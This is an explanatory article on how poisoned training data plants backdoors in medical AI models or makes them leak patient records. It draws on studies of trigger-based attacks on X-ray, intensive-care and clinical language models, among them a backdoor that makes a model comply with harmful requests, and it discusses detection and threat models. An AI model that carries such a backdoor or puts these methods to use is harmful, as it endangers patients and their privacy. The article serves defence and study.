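# How poisoned training data makes medical AI misclassify or leak patient records, and how to detect it

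## What poisoning, backdoors and leakage mean in a medical model

A medical AI model learns from the records of past patients to do a task such as reading X-rays, estimating a patient's risk of death or summarizing clinical notes. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The poisoned model may give a wrong answer that the attacker chose, or it may reveal patient records from its training data. Models can also leak records without being poisoned, because they retain some of their training data in recoverable form.

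In November 2025 a cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organizations, named model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026). The evidence on medical models comes mostly from researchers who attacked models of their own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, lists real poisoning cases against a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but none against a hospital.

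### How a medical model learns

An X-ray classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and puts out a probability for every label on its list, such as "normal" or "collapsed lung". Between input and output lies a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters (written θ). Developers start from images that doctors have already labelled. A loss function L measures how far the network's output F_θ(x) for an image x lies from the correct label z, and the training program adjusts θ to make the sum over all S examples as small as it can:

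L(F_θ(x₁), z₁) + L(F_θ(x₂), z₂) + … + L(F_θ(x_S), z_S)

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a sum with one term for each training example. A poison sample is a training example that an attacker added or changed, and training treats its term like any other. If many poison samples share a pattern and the same wrong label, parameters that link the pattern to that label reduce the loss, so training will tend to find them.

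Backdoor attacks work the same way on tabular health records. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) used records of 21,139 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible research database. Each patient's record is a table of 17 measurements, including temperature, weight and oxygen saturation, over 48 one-hour slots, with a label for whether the patient died. About 57% of the 816 cells per patient are empty, because some measurements, such as weight, aren't taken every hour.

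A language model trains by predicting the next word or word fragment of real text, so clinical notes need no doctor to label them. The model can score well on this task by reproducing training sentences exactly. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason clinical models may memorize more, which is that clinicians copy passages from old notes into new ones. Developers can also train a language model to output a label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors in four clinical language models that predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III data.

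Few developers train a model from scratch. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes the prevailing practice as pretraining a model on a large public dataset and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Pretraining gives the model general abilities, such as picking out edges and shapes in an image or following the grammar of a sentence, and fine-tuning adapts them to the local task. Some medical developers add a stage between the two, called continued pretraining, in which a general language model is trained further to predict the next word in medical text. Ronaghi and colleagues did this with 378,035 notes from 192 family practices.

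Fine-tuning saves time and money, but the resulting model depends on parameters that someone else produced, and fine-tuning does not erase everything stored in them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found that up to 87% of the content models memorized during continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks. Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning, though how well they survive varies considerably between models.

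### An invented hospital group

Eastmere is an invented hospital group, and every figure about it is made up for illustration. It runs two models. Its X-ray classifier was trained on 1,000,000 labelled images, some from Eastmere's own hospitals and some from public collections. Its language model, which doctors use to draft discharge summaries, is a pretrained model that Eastmere downloaded and fine-tuned on 400,000 clinical notes. One poison sample in every thousand training examples would mean 1,000 X-rays or 400 notes.

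### Backdoors, triggers and the attacks that resemble them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model before deployment, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, phrase or combination of values, called the trigger. At Eastmere, the trigger might be a small mark on an X-ray or an odd phrase in a note.

Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker with the right access could instead alter the training code or supply a tampered-with starting model. Poisoning also doesn't always create a backdoor. Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate for all patients, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routine performance monitoring usually catches this because accuracy drops sharply. Others change the model's answer on a few cases chosen in advance, without using a trigger.

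Researchers poisoned a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, both times to make the whole system useless. In 2017, *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, showed that a poisoned image classifier could pass its accuracy tests and still fail when an image contained the attacker's trigger. Vassilev and colleagues count this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. At about the same time, another team published a version that blended the trigger into the training images.

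People often run backdoors together with three other kinds of attack, and the remedies differ.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model intact and, after deployment, searches for a small change to an input that flips the model's answer. Joe and colleagues point out that this search takes repeated computation and sometimes full access to the model. With a backdoor, the attacker does this work before deployment and then only has to add a known trigger to the input, which even a medical device with little computing power could do. However, the attacker needs some influence over both the training and the input.

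Prompt injection is an attack on language models that also happens during use. The model receives its developers' instructions and outside documents through the same channel, as text, so an attacker can write instructions into a document that the model will read. Suppose a referral letter to Eastmere contains a hidden sentence telling the model to leave an allergy out of its summary. The sentence doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting the letter ends the problem. If the letter instead contained a backdoor's trigger, deleting it would fix that summary but leave the backdoor in the model.

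An intruder can steal records from Eastmere's database without using a model, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity. Theft and poisoning can overlap, since an intruder who can also write to the database could plant poison samples there. But locking the database afterwards does not protect records that a model has already memorized.

### Why a high accuracy score does not clear a model

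Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that a model handles correctly. Developers measure it on test data held out from training. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

Suppose Eastmere's classifier is tested on 10,000 X-rays, 9,000 of them normal and 1,000 showing a collapsed lung. A version without a backdoor gets 8,600 of the normal images and 900 of the collapsed lungs right, so its clean accuracy is 95.0%. A backdoored version gets 9,490 images right, or 94.9%, and no reviewer would stop a release over a difference of ten images. But when the trigger is added to the 1,000 collapsed-lung images, the backdoored version labels 970 of them normal, an attack success rate of 97%.

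That figure needs a baseline, because the honest model already misses 100 of the same patients. Its "attack success rate" is 10% with no attack, and the backdoor accounts for the other 870 misses. The rate also depends on which images are counted. If an evaluator added the trigger to all 10,000 X-rays and counted every "normal" answer as a success, the honest model would score 87%, because most of the patients really are normal. Joe et al. and Truong et al. avoid this by testing the trigger only on cases whose true label differs from the attacker's target.

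A larger test set helps little. If the trigger pattern appeared by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary X-rays, a test set of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing even one example.

The published experiments follow this pattern. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues measured an average error on clean images of 0.50% for an honest network and 0.48% for a backdoored one, so the compromised network looked very slightly better. It gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Their second test used photographs of US traffic signs and three stickers as triggers, with the aim of making stop signs read as speed-limit signs:

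| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square sticker | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb sticker | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower sticker | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the averages are close enough for the backdoored networks to pass validation. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class that the attack aimed at, fell in every case, by 12 points with the bomb sticker, and most of this drop did not show in the average. There was only one network per sticker, so chance may explain part of the drop. The result is a reason to check accuracy label by label, but this check is not a dependable test for backdoors.

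Results on medical data are similar. Joe and colleagues poisoned up to 5% of the training records for their death-prediction task and reached an average attack success rate of 97% across three types of model. The models' ordinary performance barely changed, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. For medical images, *BAPLe++* (2026) reports that an earlier method, BAPLe, achieved attack success rates above 90% on several large pretrained models, while the models remained accurate on clean images.

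Not every backdoor attack works so well. When Truong and colleagues varied the network design, trigger and dataset, several combinations had attack success rates above 60%, while others were far lower. The choice of trigger greatly affected attack success but had very little effect on accuracy, so a good accuracy score cannot rule out a backdoor or show how strong one is.

### Two harms: a chosen wrong answer and a disclosed record

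A misclassification chosen by an attacker harms the patient being treated. Security researchers call this kind of harm a violation of integrity. In the death-prediction task, the attacker could make low-risk patients look likely to die, which might divert staff and beds to them, or make high-risk patients look safe. Joe and colleagues had similar success with both, although a missed emergency and a false alarm have very different consequences on a ward.

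Disclosure violates privacy and harms people who may have left the hospital years ago. Training data extraction means recovering training records from a model, for instance when Eastmere's language model writes out part of a real patient's note. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this can be a disclosure in itself. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

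Either of Eastmere's models can give wrong results or leak patient information. The X-ray classifier writes no text, but its probabilities may reveal who was in its training data. The language model could leave a cancer out of a summary when a trigger phrase appears. An attacker must tamper with a model to cause a chosen misclassification through a backdoor, but a model can leak records without any tampering. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to assist with diagnosis. They planted nothing in the models, which still regenerated 3,192 instances of protected health information, the identifying details that US privacy law covers. Poisoning can make such leakage worse or let an attacker trigger it.

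### Why removing names is not enough

Stripping names and other identifiers from records before training helps prevent disclosure, but it leaves several gaps.

Software that removes names from medical notes misses some of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a test in which a neural network trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. If each of Eastmere's 400,000 notes contained one name, 244,000 names would stay in the training data at the 39% rate and 12,000 at the 97% rate. A tool's score on the notes its developers used is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work at Eastmere, which would have to check it on a sample of its own notes.

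Text can still identify a patient after the names are removed. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs of their fine-tuned models and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive information that falls outside the standard definitions of protected health information, including family relationships, treatment details and highly sensitive diagnoses. A relative or coworker might recognize the patient from a few of these details.

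An attacker may also already know who a patient is and use the model to infer their medical history. Ronaghi and colleagues gave their model a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, which a billing clerk or a member of the household might know, and had it write a note. The notes distinguished patients with a recorded abortion from those without one with an AUC of 0.91, and the AUC for HIV was 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Age, occupation and other public facts gave results no better than guessing. The training notes still contained identifiers, so the experiment does not measure what a model would reveal after their careful removal. Removal would probably have weakened the link between the details of a visit and the diagnosis, but it would have to cover dates, doctors and practices as well as names.

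In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, knows whose it is, and tries to determine only whether the model was trained on it. The attack therefore doesn't depend on names in the training data.

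## Working out who could tamper, and how much tampering is enough

A hospital can start by listing everyone who can change anything used in training, then check what each of them can read. Write access to the records, labels, code or starting model may be enough to cause a chosen wrong answer, though a backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger into a patient's input later. An attacker who wants patient records usually also needs to read either the finished model's answers or a copy of its parameters. The last column of the table covers only records that the person could not already open.

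| Who | Can write | Can read | Chosen wrong answer? | Disclosure of records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who enter or label records | Records and labels that their job covers | Those records, and often the model's answers | Yes | Yes, if they can query the model |
| Outside data suppliers and labelling contractors | The data or labels they deliver | Their own data | Yes | Only if they can also query the model |
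| Authors of public web text | Pages that end up in a pretraining dataset | Answers of models open to the public | Yes, mainly in language models | Only if they can also query the model |
| Partner hospitals in joint training | Their own records and model updates | Their own records and the shared model | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers of a downloaded model | Every starting parameter | Nothing at the hospital by default | Yes | Only if they can query the fine-tuned model or get a copy |
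| Writers of training code | Anything the code handles during training | Potentially every training record | Yes | Yes |

### The routes in practice

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats routine staff access as the main threat. Its typical attacker is a radiology technician, pathology worker or data analyst who adds records as part of their job but cannot alter the training code or the deployed system. At Eastmere, a technician who files 40 X-rays a day would handle 250 in under seven working days.

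Patients can also put false information into medical records. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to give scripted medical histories at real appointments, which AI transcription software then records as genuine notes. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario.

Outside suppliers are harder for a hospital to watch. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning web pages. For web pages, they cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters a training dataset. That would be about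 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

A hospital that never collects web text may still depend on it through a downloaded model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes how clinical researchers share and reuse pretrained language models. Some of these models were trained on published biomedical articles, and others on hospital records with the identifiers removed.

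The supplier of a downloaded model can tamper with it without using poison samples. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers directly edited 1.1% of a language model's parameters and made it repeat false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts. Even perfect screening of a hospital's own training data would miss this attack, because the tampering is in the model the hospital downloaded.

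Partner hospitals can tamper through federated learning, a form of joint training in which each hospital keeps its data and sends only model updates to a central server. A malicious partner can poison its own records or alter its update directly, and privacy protections keep the others from inspecting its data. It also receives the shared model, so it can query it as often as it likes. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, where one hospital adds 250 poison samples. The samples make up only 0.025% of the combined data but about 1.25% of that hospital's records. They are therefore easiest to notice at the hospital that added them, which the others have no reason to trust.

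Training code gives an attacker the widest access, because it reads every training record and sets every model parameter. Tampered code could plant a backdoor without changing the stored data, or it could copy records elsewhere. Abtahi and colleagues analyze only attackers without access to the code, but they point out that teams building models in-house still depend on outside pretrained models and open-source training frameworks.

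### The 250-document experiment

People who can only add data must add enough poisoned samples for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch to find out how many that takes. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need far more poison for a large model than for a small one. Souly and colleagues instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. In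 each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

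The team then tried other behaviours on existing models. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

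When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to pass an 80% success rate, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. A curve they fitted to these results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poison samples, though they warn that other curves could fit as well. But the number of samples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90 when they varied the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the parameters at each step.

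Clean data doesn't dilute the poison, probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the loss on them hardly depends on what the model does when the trigger appears. Adding a million more of them therefore does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the poisoned behavior. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model mainly needs a certain number of training steps that include poison to learn this link, but they leave the question for further work.

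It is unclear how far the figure of 250 applies to a hospital's model. The experiments used no patient records, X-rays or tables of measurements, and none of the planted behaviours leaked training data. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. It may also be easier to make a model produce gibberish than to make it miss one kind of tumour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned data.

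The researchers also didn't show that a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. When they simulated that stage, 100 or more corrective examples brought the attack success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and the rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German, and their corrective examples were German questions with English answers. A hospital that doesn't know what a backdoor does would struggle to choose such suitable examples.

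### False medical facts without a trigger

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US patient-safety agency, summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in The Pile, a large, popular text dataset for pretraining language models. The attack used no trigger, so a model that learned from the false articles might repeat their claims to any user who asked about the topic.

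According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team chose three medical topics that together made up about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They generated false material with GPT-3.5 and used it to replace either 0.5% or 1% of the information on one topic. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the team hadn't targeted.

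The researchers then lowered the amount of poison to find out how little would still do damage. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, for vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%, and that this took 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that at the same poison rate, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8% figure measures an increase, while the 7% figure includes mistakes the model would have made without poisoning. Both figures also depend on who judges the answers and by what standard.

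This attack used eight times as many documents as the 250 that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, but was much less reliable. The Pile contains many correct articles about vaccines, which counteract the false ones, whereas no ordinary text contradicts a made-up trigger phrase. The share of poison in the data therefore probably matters more for plain misinformation than for a backdoor, and the fixed count found for backdoors shouldn't be applied to misinformation.

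Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who led the work, describes it in an account from NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. According to that account, widely used open benchmarks for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models. TechSpot describes new models trained on altered copies of The Pile, which fits the rest of the NYU Langone account better than another possible reading of it, that the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. In an appraisal for physicians, Carew calls the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation, since another dataset might contain more or less reliable text on the same topics. According to AMPLYFI, a company that sells market-intelligence software, 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from vulnerable sources, such as archives of web pages.

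The team also built a program that checks medical statements in a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models generated, and it ran in near-real time on consumer hardware.

How many false alarms it raised matters just as much. AMPLYFI gives the checker's F1 score as 85.7%, although a company blog is a weak source for this. F1 combines sensitivity, the share of harmful passages that a test catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

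F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

With a sensitivity of 91.9%, the precision works out to about 80%, so about one alarm in five was false. That proportion would probably be higher in a hospital, because harmful passages should be rare there. If half of the test passages were harmful, the checker flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only 1% of the passages in daily use were harmful, about 4% of alarms would be correct, and staff might soon stop reading them.

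A checker that compares a model's output with accepted medical knowledge would do little against leaks of patient records. The medical statements in a leaked record may be accurate, in which case the checker would not flag them.

### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice in health care?

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%, and that the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If they are right, Eastmere is no safer with a million X-rays than it would be with ten thousand.

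Most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. Abtahi and colleagues list a medical use for each type of model, but they also list the conditions under which researchers tested it:

| Medical use | Type of model | Poison samples | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documentation and diagnosis | Language model | 250–500 | Standard language datasets |
| Clinical decision support | Language model | 100–250 | Controlled experiments with synthetic feedback |
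| Radiology and pathology | Convolutional network, a common design for reading images | 100–500 | General image collections and some medical ones |
| Interpreting medical images | Vision transformer, a newer design for reading images | 200–400 | General image benchmarks |
| Joint training across hospitals | Language model | 250 | Simulation with one malicious participant |
| Scheduling | Agent that learns from rewards | 150–300 | Simulated environments |

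Only the row on radiology and pathology mentions medical data. Four of the authors also wrote a newspaper article, *Veneno digital* ("Digital poison"; Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 41 works as key studies of security in medical AI. Its readers could easily conclude that 41 teams had attacked medical models.

Some of the numbers are also hard to trace. Abtahi and colleagues state that about 200 to 400 poison samples are enough to compromise an image classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite BadNets for this, but BadNets used handwritten digits and traffic signs. For vision transformers, they cite a 2018 paper, which predates that design by about two years. Their appendix lists other studies that may support these numbers.

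Their explanation of the effect, that training repeats the poison samples, isn't convincing either. Training usually passes over the data several times, so 250 poison samples would give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes, but the clean samples are repeated just as often. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poison samples mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning runs with only one pass, so repetition can't be the main reason.

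The best evidence for the claim is the 250-document experiment, which used language models trained on general text. A direct test for medicine would keep the number of poison samples fixed and train models on, for example, 10,000, 100,000 and a million patients' X-rays. Abtahi and colleagues don't identify such a test. Medical backdoor experiments show that poisoning works on patient data, but Joe and colleagues, for instance, reported their poison as a share of the training records, up to 5%.

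Abtahi and colleagues are more cautious about their own attack scenarios. They rate their confidence in five of the eight as medium, which means that studies in related fields support them, and in the other three as low. They rate none as high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

The claim doesn't cover leakage. The success rates measure how often a model misbehaves on triggered inputs, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of privacy attacks is limited. An attacker who wants a model to reveal another patient's record might need far fewer or far more than 100 poison samples.

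It is still sensible to plan as if a few hundred poison samples could plant a backdoor, however large the dataset. A count is therefore more useful than a percentage when a hospital decides whose access to restrict. The hospital can then ask who could add or relabel 250 records without a second person looking at them. But 100 samples isn't a safe lower limit, because 20 were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo at the highest learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried, and a hospital's fine-tuning run resembles that experiment more than it resembles pretraining.

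### Real incidents in medicine

A limited news search found no documented case of anyone poisoning a medical model in use. Abtahi and colleagues say their scenarios are not documented incidents.

Recent incidents at hospitals involved misuse of patient data rather than tampering. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, reports that a worker put patient data into an AI tool the institution had not approved. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, covers an investigation at Weill Cornell Medicine into the improper use. These cases show that insiders sometimes mishandle data they can reach, but altering records to influence a model takes write access and a different motive.

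The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoored model can pass its accuracy tests and its mistakes can look like ordinary ones. If hospitals discovered and published one poisoning in twenty, the chance of hearing about none would be about 60% if there had been ten poisonings and below 1% if there had been a hundred. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against widespread poisoning, unless hospitals detect or publish a much smaller share of cases, but it can't rule out a handful.

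Nobody knows the real detection rate. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a poisoned medical model would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years. This is expert judgement, and it can't be compared with a measured delay because there is no confirmed case.

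## How a trigger makes a medical model misclassify

To plant a backdoor by data poisoning, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the answer they want. Ordinary training does the rest. Call a clean training example (x, z), where x is the input and z its correct label. Write T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the attacker's target label. Each poison sample is then a pair (T(x), t), made from an input whose correct label is not t. The loss that training reduces now has two parts:

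[sum over clean examples of L(F_θ(x), z)] + [sum over poison samples of L(F_θ(T(x)), t)]

The poison rate is the fraction of training examples that are poison samples. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also covers "clean-label" poisoning, in which the poison samples keep their correct labels, so a doctor who rechecked the labels would find nothing wrong. The experiments on health records and pneumonia X-rays described below all changed the labels.

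### Why the model learns the trigger

Suppose Eastmere's classifier only distinguishes normal X-rays from those showing a collapsed lung, by adding up evidence into a score s. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into p, the probability that the X-ray is normal. One term in the score is w × c, where c is 1 if the image contains the trigger mark and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w starts at zero. For a typical collapsed lung, the other terms add up to −3, so p is 4.7%.

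At each step, the training program changes w in proportion to (z − p) × c, where z is 1 for an image labelled normal and 0 for one labelled collapsed lung. On a clean image c is 0, so w doesn't change. A poison sample shows a collapsed lung with the mark but is labelled "normal", so z − p is 0.953 and w goes up, and no example lowers it again. Once w reaches 6, a collapsed lung with the mark scores +3, and the model gives "normal" a probability of 95.3%. The same X-ray without the mark still scores −3, which is why accuracy on clean images barely changes.

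The poison samples also push the model towards treating all collapsed lungs as normal. But if 100,000 of Eastmere's million X-rays show a collapsed lung with the correct label, they outnumber the 250 poison samples by 400 to one and easily outweigh that push. These clean examples do not counteract the poison samples' effect on w.

A real neural network has no ready-made c and must learn to detect the mark from the pixels. A fixed mark is usually much easier to detect than a disease, whose appearance varies from patient to patient. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), the model learns the trigger "as a strong feature of the target label". The attack also works on simpler models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers on small pictures of digits and clothing, and the attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every condition. With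 5% of the digits poisoned, a logistic regression, the kind of model in the Eastmere example, gave the attacker's label on 98.6% of triggered images, while its clean accuracy changed by 0.05 percentage points.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) formally requires that at least one classifier the training program could produce make no errors on either the clean or the poisoned examples. The program can then fit the poisoned examples without losing accuracy on the clean ones. The requirement fails if many clean inputs already contain the trigger pattern with a different label, because no classifier can fit both sets of labels.

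### Intensive-care records

The earliest medical experiments of this kind used tables of measurements and models that are small by current standards, but they still show what a trigger looks like in a health record. In the 2021 experiment on MIMIC-III records, Joe and colleagues attacked models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die.

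The researchers' trigger was a fixed table of small upward and downward shifts, one for every measurement and hour. In each trial, they added these shifts to a random set of survivors' records, relabelled those patients as deaths and trained three models: a logistic regression, a small neural network and an LSTM, a network that processes the measurements hour by hour. They then added the same shifts to survivors' records in the test data and counted how many the models classified as deaths. They ran five trials for each setting, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, and also tested the reverse attack, which aimed to make the models classify dying patients as survivors.

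Adding a trigger to these measurements is harder than marking an image because they mix data types. Twelve of the 17 are continuous, such as temperature, and five are categories, such as the eye-opening grade on a coma scale. Random noise of the kind that works on pixels would make an adult's height change from hour to hour. The team therefore let each measurement vary only about as much as it does in real patients and kept the categorical measurements categorical.

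Missing values also limit the trigger. Most of the cells are empty, and a patient with a new weight recorded every hour would look odd, so the team left the empty cells alone. On average, the trigger could then occupy only about 350 of the 816 cells, and those cells differed from patient to patient, so the models had to learn the trigger from partial copies.

The models still learned the trigger, and the attack's success rate reached 97% to 100% with the strongest version. The rate fell when the team weakened the shifts or poisoned less of the training data. The LSTM was the most resistant. Joe and colleagues suspect that it relied mostly on the last few hours of data, so only the end of the trigger had much effect. The attack worked better when they added the shifts after filling in the missing values, but an attacker could do this only if they knew how the hospital fills in those values.

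In 2022, Joe, Park and colleagues used the pattern of missing values as the trigger (*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*). Developers often give a model a second table, called a mask, that marks each cell as measured or filled in. The mask improves predictions, partly because what gets measured reflects how ill a patient seems. It also lets an attacker use a yes-or-no pattern across all 816 cells, which the model learns more easily than faint shifts in the values of some cells.

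Poisoning 0.4% of the training data gave the attack a 98% success rate against the simplest of four models, while the 2021 method needed 3%. Poisoning 2% lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out deaths without too many false alarms, by as much as 0.45 on triggered records but by only about 0.01 on average on clean ones. The team also made the backdoor work mainly on patients heavier than 80 kg, so a tester who tried a suspected trigger on a few lighter patients might wrongly clear the model.

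Joe and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that a model may not learn the trigger if it doesn't take the mask as an input. A hospital could therefore check whether the mask improves its own model enough to justify using it.

The 2022 experiment also shows that poisoning can lower clean accuracy when it affects a large share of one class. With 5% of the training data poisoned to make deaths look like survivals, the models became noticeably worse at ordinary cases. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so the attack had relabelled about 37% of all the deaths. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a classifier of vehicle sounds. Poisoning 0.5% of the data affected about 26% of the truck recordings, and the model then classified 94.87% of trucks as cars, so it could barely recognise trucks even without the trigger. A rare disease in a medical dataset would be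 just as exposed, which is another reason to check accuracy separately for each label.

### X-rays and tissue images

The clearest recent imaging result comes from *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a preprint by a single author. The experiment used PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays with 4,708 training images. The trigger was a small white square, and the target label was "normal", so a successful attack hid pneumonia. The author trained five networks at each poison rate, and these are the averages:

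| Poison rate | Poison samples | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 471 | 75.6% | 100.0% |

Networks trained without poison (top row) called only 2.9% of the marked pneumonia cases normal. With 47 poison samples, the networks called nearly all the marked cases normal, and accuracy was if anything slightly higher. The drop in accuracy at 10% comes largely from one network that got only 46.8% of the test images right, while the other four averaged 82.8%. The cause was not found.

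These images measure 28 by 28 pixels, far too small for a diagnosis. The square is 3 pixels wide, equivalent to a mark more than 200 pixels wide on a 2,000 by 2,000 X-ray. A radiologist would notice a mark that size, but if software sorts the images first, nobody might look. The experiment shows that the mechanism works on chest X-rays, but it provides little evidence of how well a less obvious mark would work at clinical resolution.

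*Birds look like cars* (2025) used skin-lesion photographs and bone X-rays to test an attack on a type of network that explains its answers by showing which parts of an image it relied on. The attack placed one of four triggers in a random corner of each image. The network changed its label for about 85% of triggered images. Varying the trigger and its position probably made it harder for the network to learn than a fixed square.

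Larger medical image models can be backdoored in a different way. A model such as MedCLIP, trained on X-rays and their reports, turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers, then picks the disease name whose list is closest to the image's. A developer can adapt it through prompt learning, which adjusts a few numbers placed in front of each disease name without changing the model itself. *BAPLe++* planted a backdoor during this step using only 32 images per class, 5% of them poisoned.

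The attack adjusted the prompt and an almost invisible noise pattern together. On a COVID-19 X-ray dataset, the attack success rate was 99.6%, while MedCLIP's accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.2% with an unpoisoned prompt to 81.3%. On X-rays from MIMIC, clean accuracy fell more, from 58.5% to 47.2%.

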